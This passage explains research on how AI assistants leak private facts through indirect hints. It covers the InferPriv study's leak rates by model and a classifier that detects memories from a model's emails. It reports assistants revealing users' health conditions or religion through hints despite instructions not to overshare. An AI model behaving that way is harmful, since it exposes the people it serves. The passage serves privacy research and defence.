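Secret words and codes are artificial, but assistants can leak personal facts in similar ways. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants memories about invented users, then had the assistants answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. Some of the memories indicated a health condition, a religion or money troubles that the assistant did not need to mention for the task. For example, an assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

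A second model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the user. The researchers sampled five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of the five led to a correct guess. They then subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the sensitive memories were absent. The table shows the results when the assistant was instructed not to overshare.

| Assistant | Fact named in the reply | Fact inferred from the reply |
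|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Part of the gap comes from a narrow definition of naming a fact. A reply counted as naming diabetes only if it contained a term such as "diabetic" or "T1D". A reply that mentioned insulin counted as a hint, although most people would immediately infer diabetes from it. Other hints were much weaker, such as someone with insomnia asking for a quiet room.

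Many of these hints came from attempts to help. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant can often meet the need without explaining it. For example, it can ask whether the room has a fridge and not mention the medicine. Removing the name of the condition from the assistant's memory made almost no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol, because the remaining details led it to make similar requests.

Some hints are too slight for an ordinary reader to notice. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of memories about one invented user, then trained a classifier to infer from the model's emails which memories it had been given. The classifier detected 14.0% of the memories that were present, while a language model looking for explicit mentions detected 8.2% at the same false alarm rate. In one case, the classifier correctly detected a memory about books on adoption, although the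 email never mentioned them.

### Why exact matching misses hints

Traces of meaning are mainly a risk to secrets with strong associations, such as an illness, a religion or a company's shortage of cash. A random key has no such associations. These traces do more harm when the reader already has a short list of possibilities, as a colleague might when wondering why someone keeps taking time off. Numerical traces are a risk to short codes of a known length, especially when the instructions single out the code as secret. They are much less dangerous to long keys, because even several recovered digits leave too many possibilities to try.

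An exact-match test would have reported no leaks in the story experiment, because the secret words never appeared. A test that also looked for synonyms would have missed the angry man in the story about patience.

For short codes, exact matching can rank models in the wrong order. A model that ignores a two-digit code will sometimes write the same number by coincidence, and the test will count this as a leak. But a model that always avoids the number will pass, even though a decoder can detect the avoidance.

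To detect either kind of trace, researchers have to compare what a model writes with different secrets, or with and without a secret. If a reader or a trained decoder can tell the outputs apart better than chance, the text carries information about the secret. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a real defence would make the model's output almost the same whatever the protected value is. They think developers could train a model to do this for a short code whose possible values are all known, but see no clear way to do it for secrets in ordinary language.
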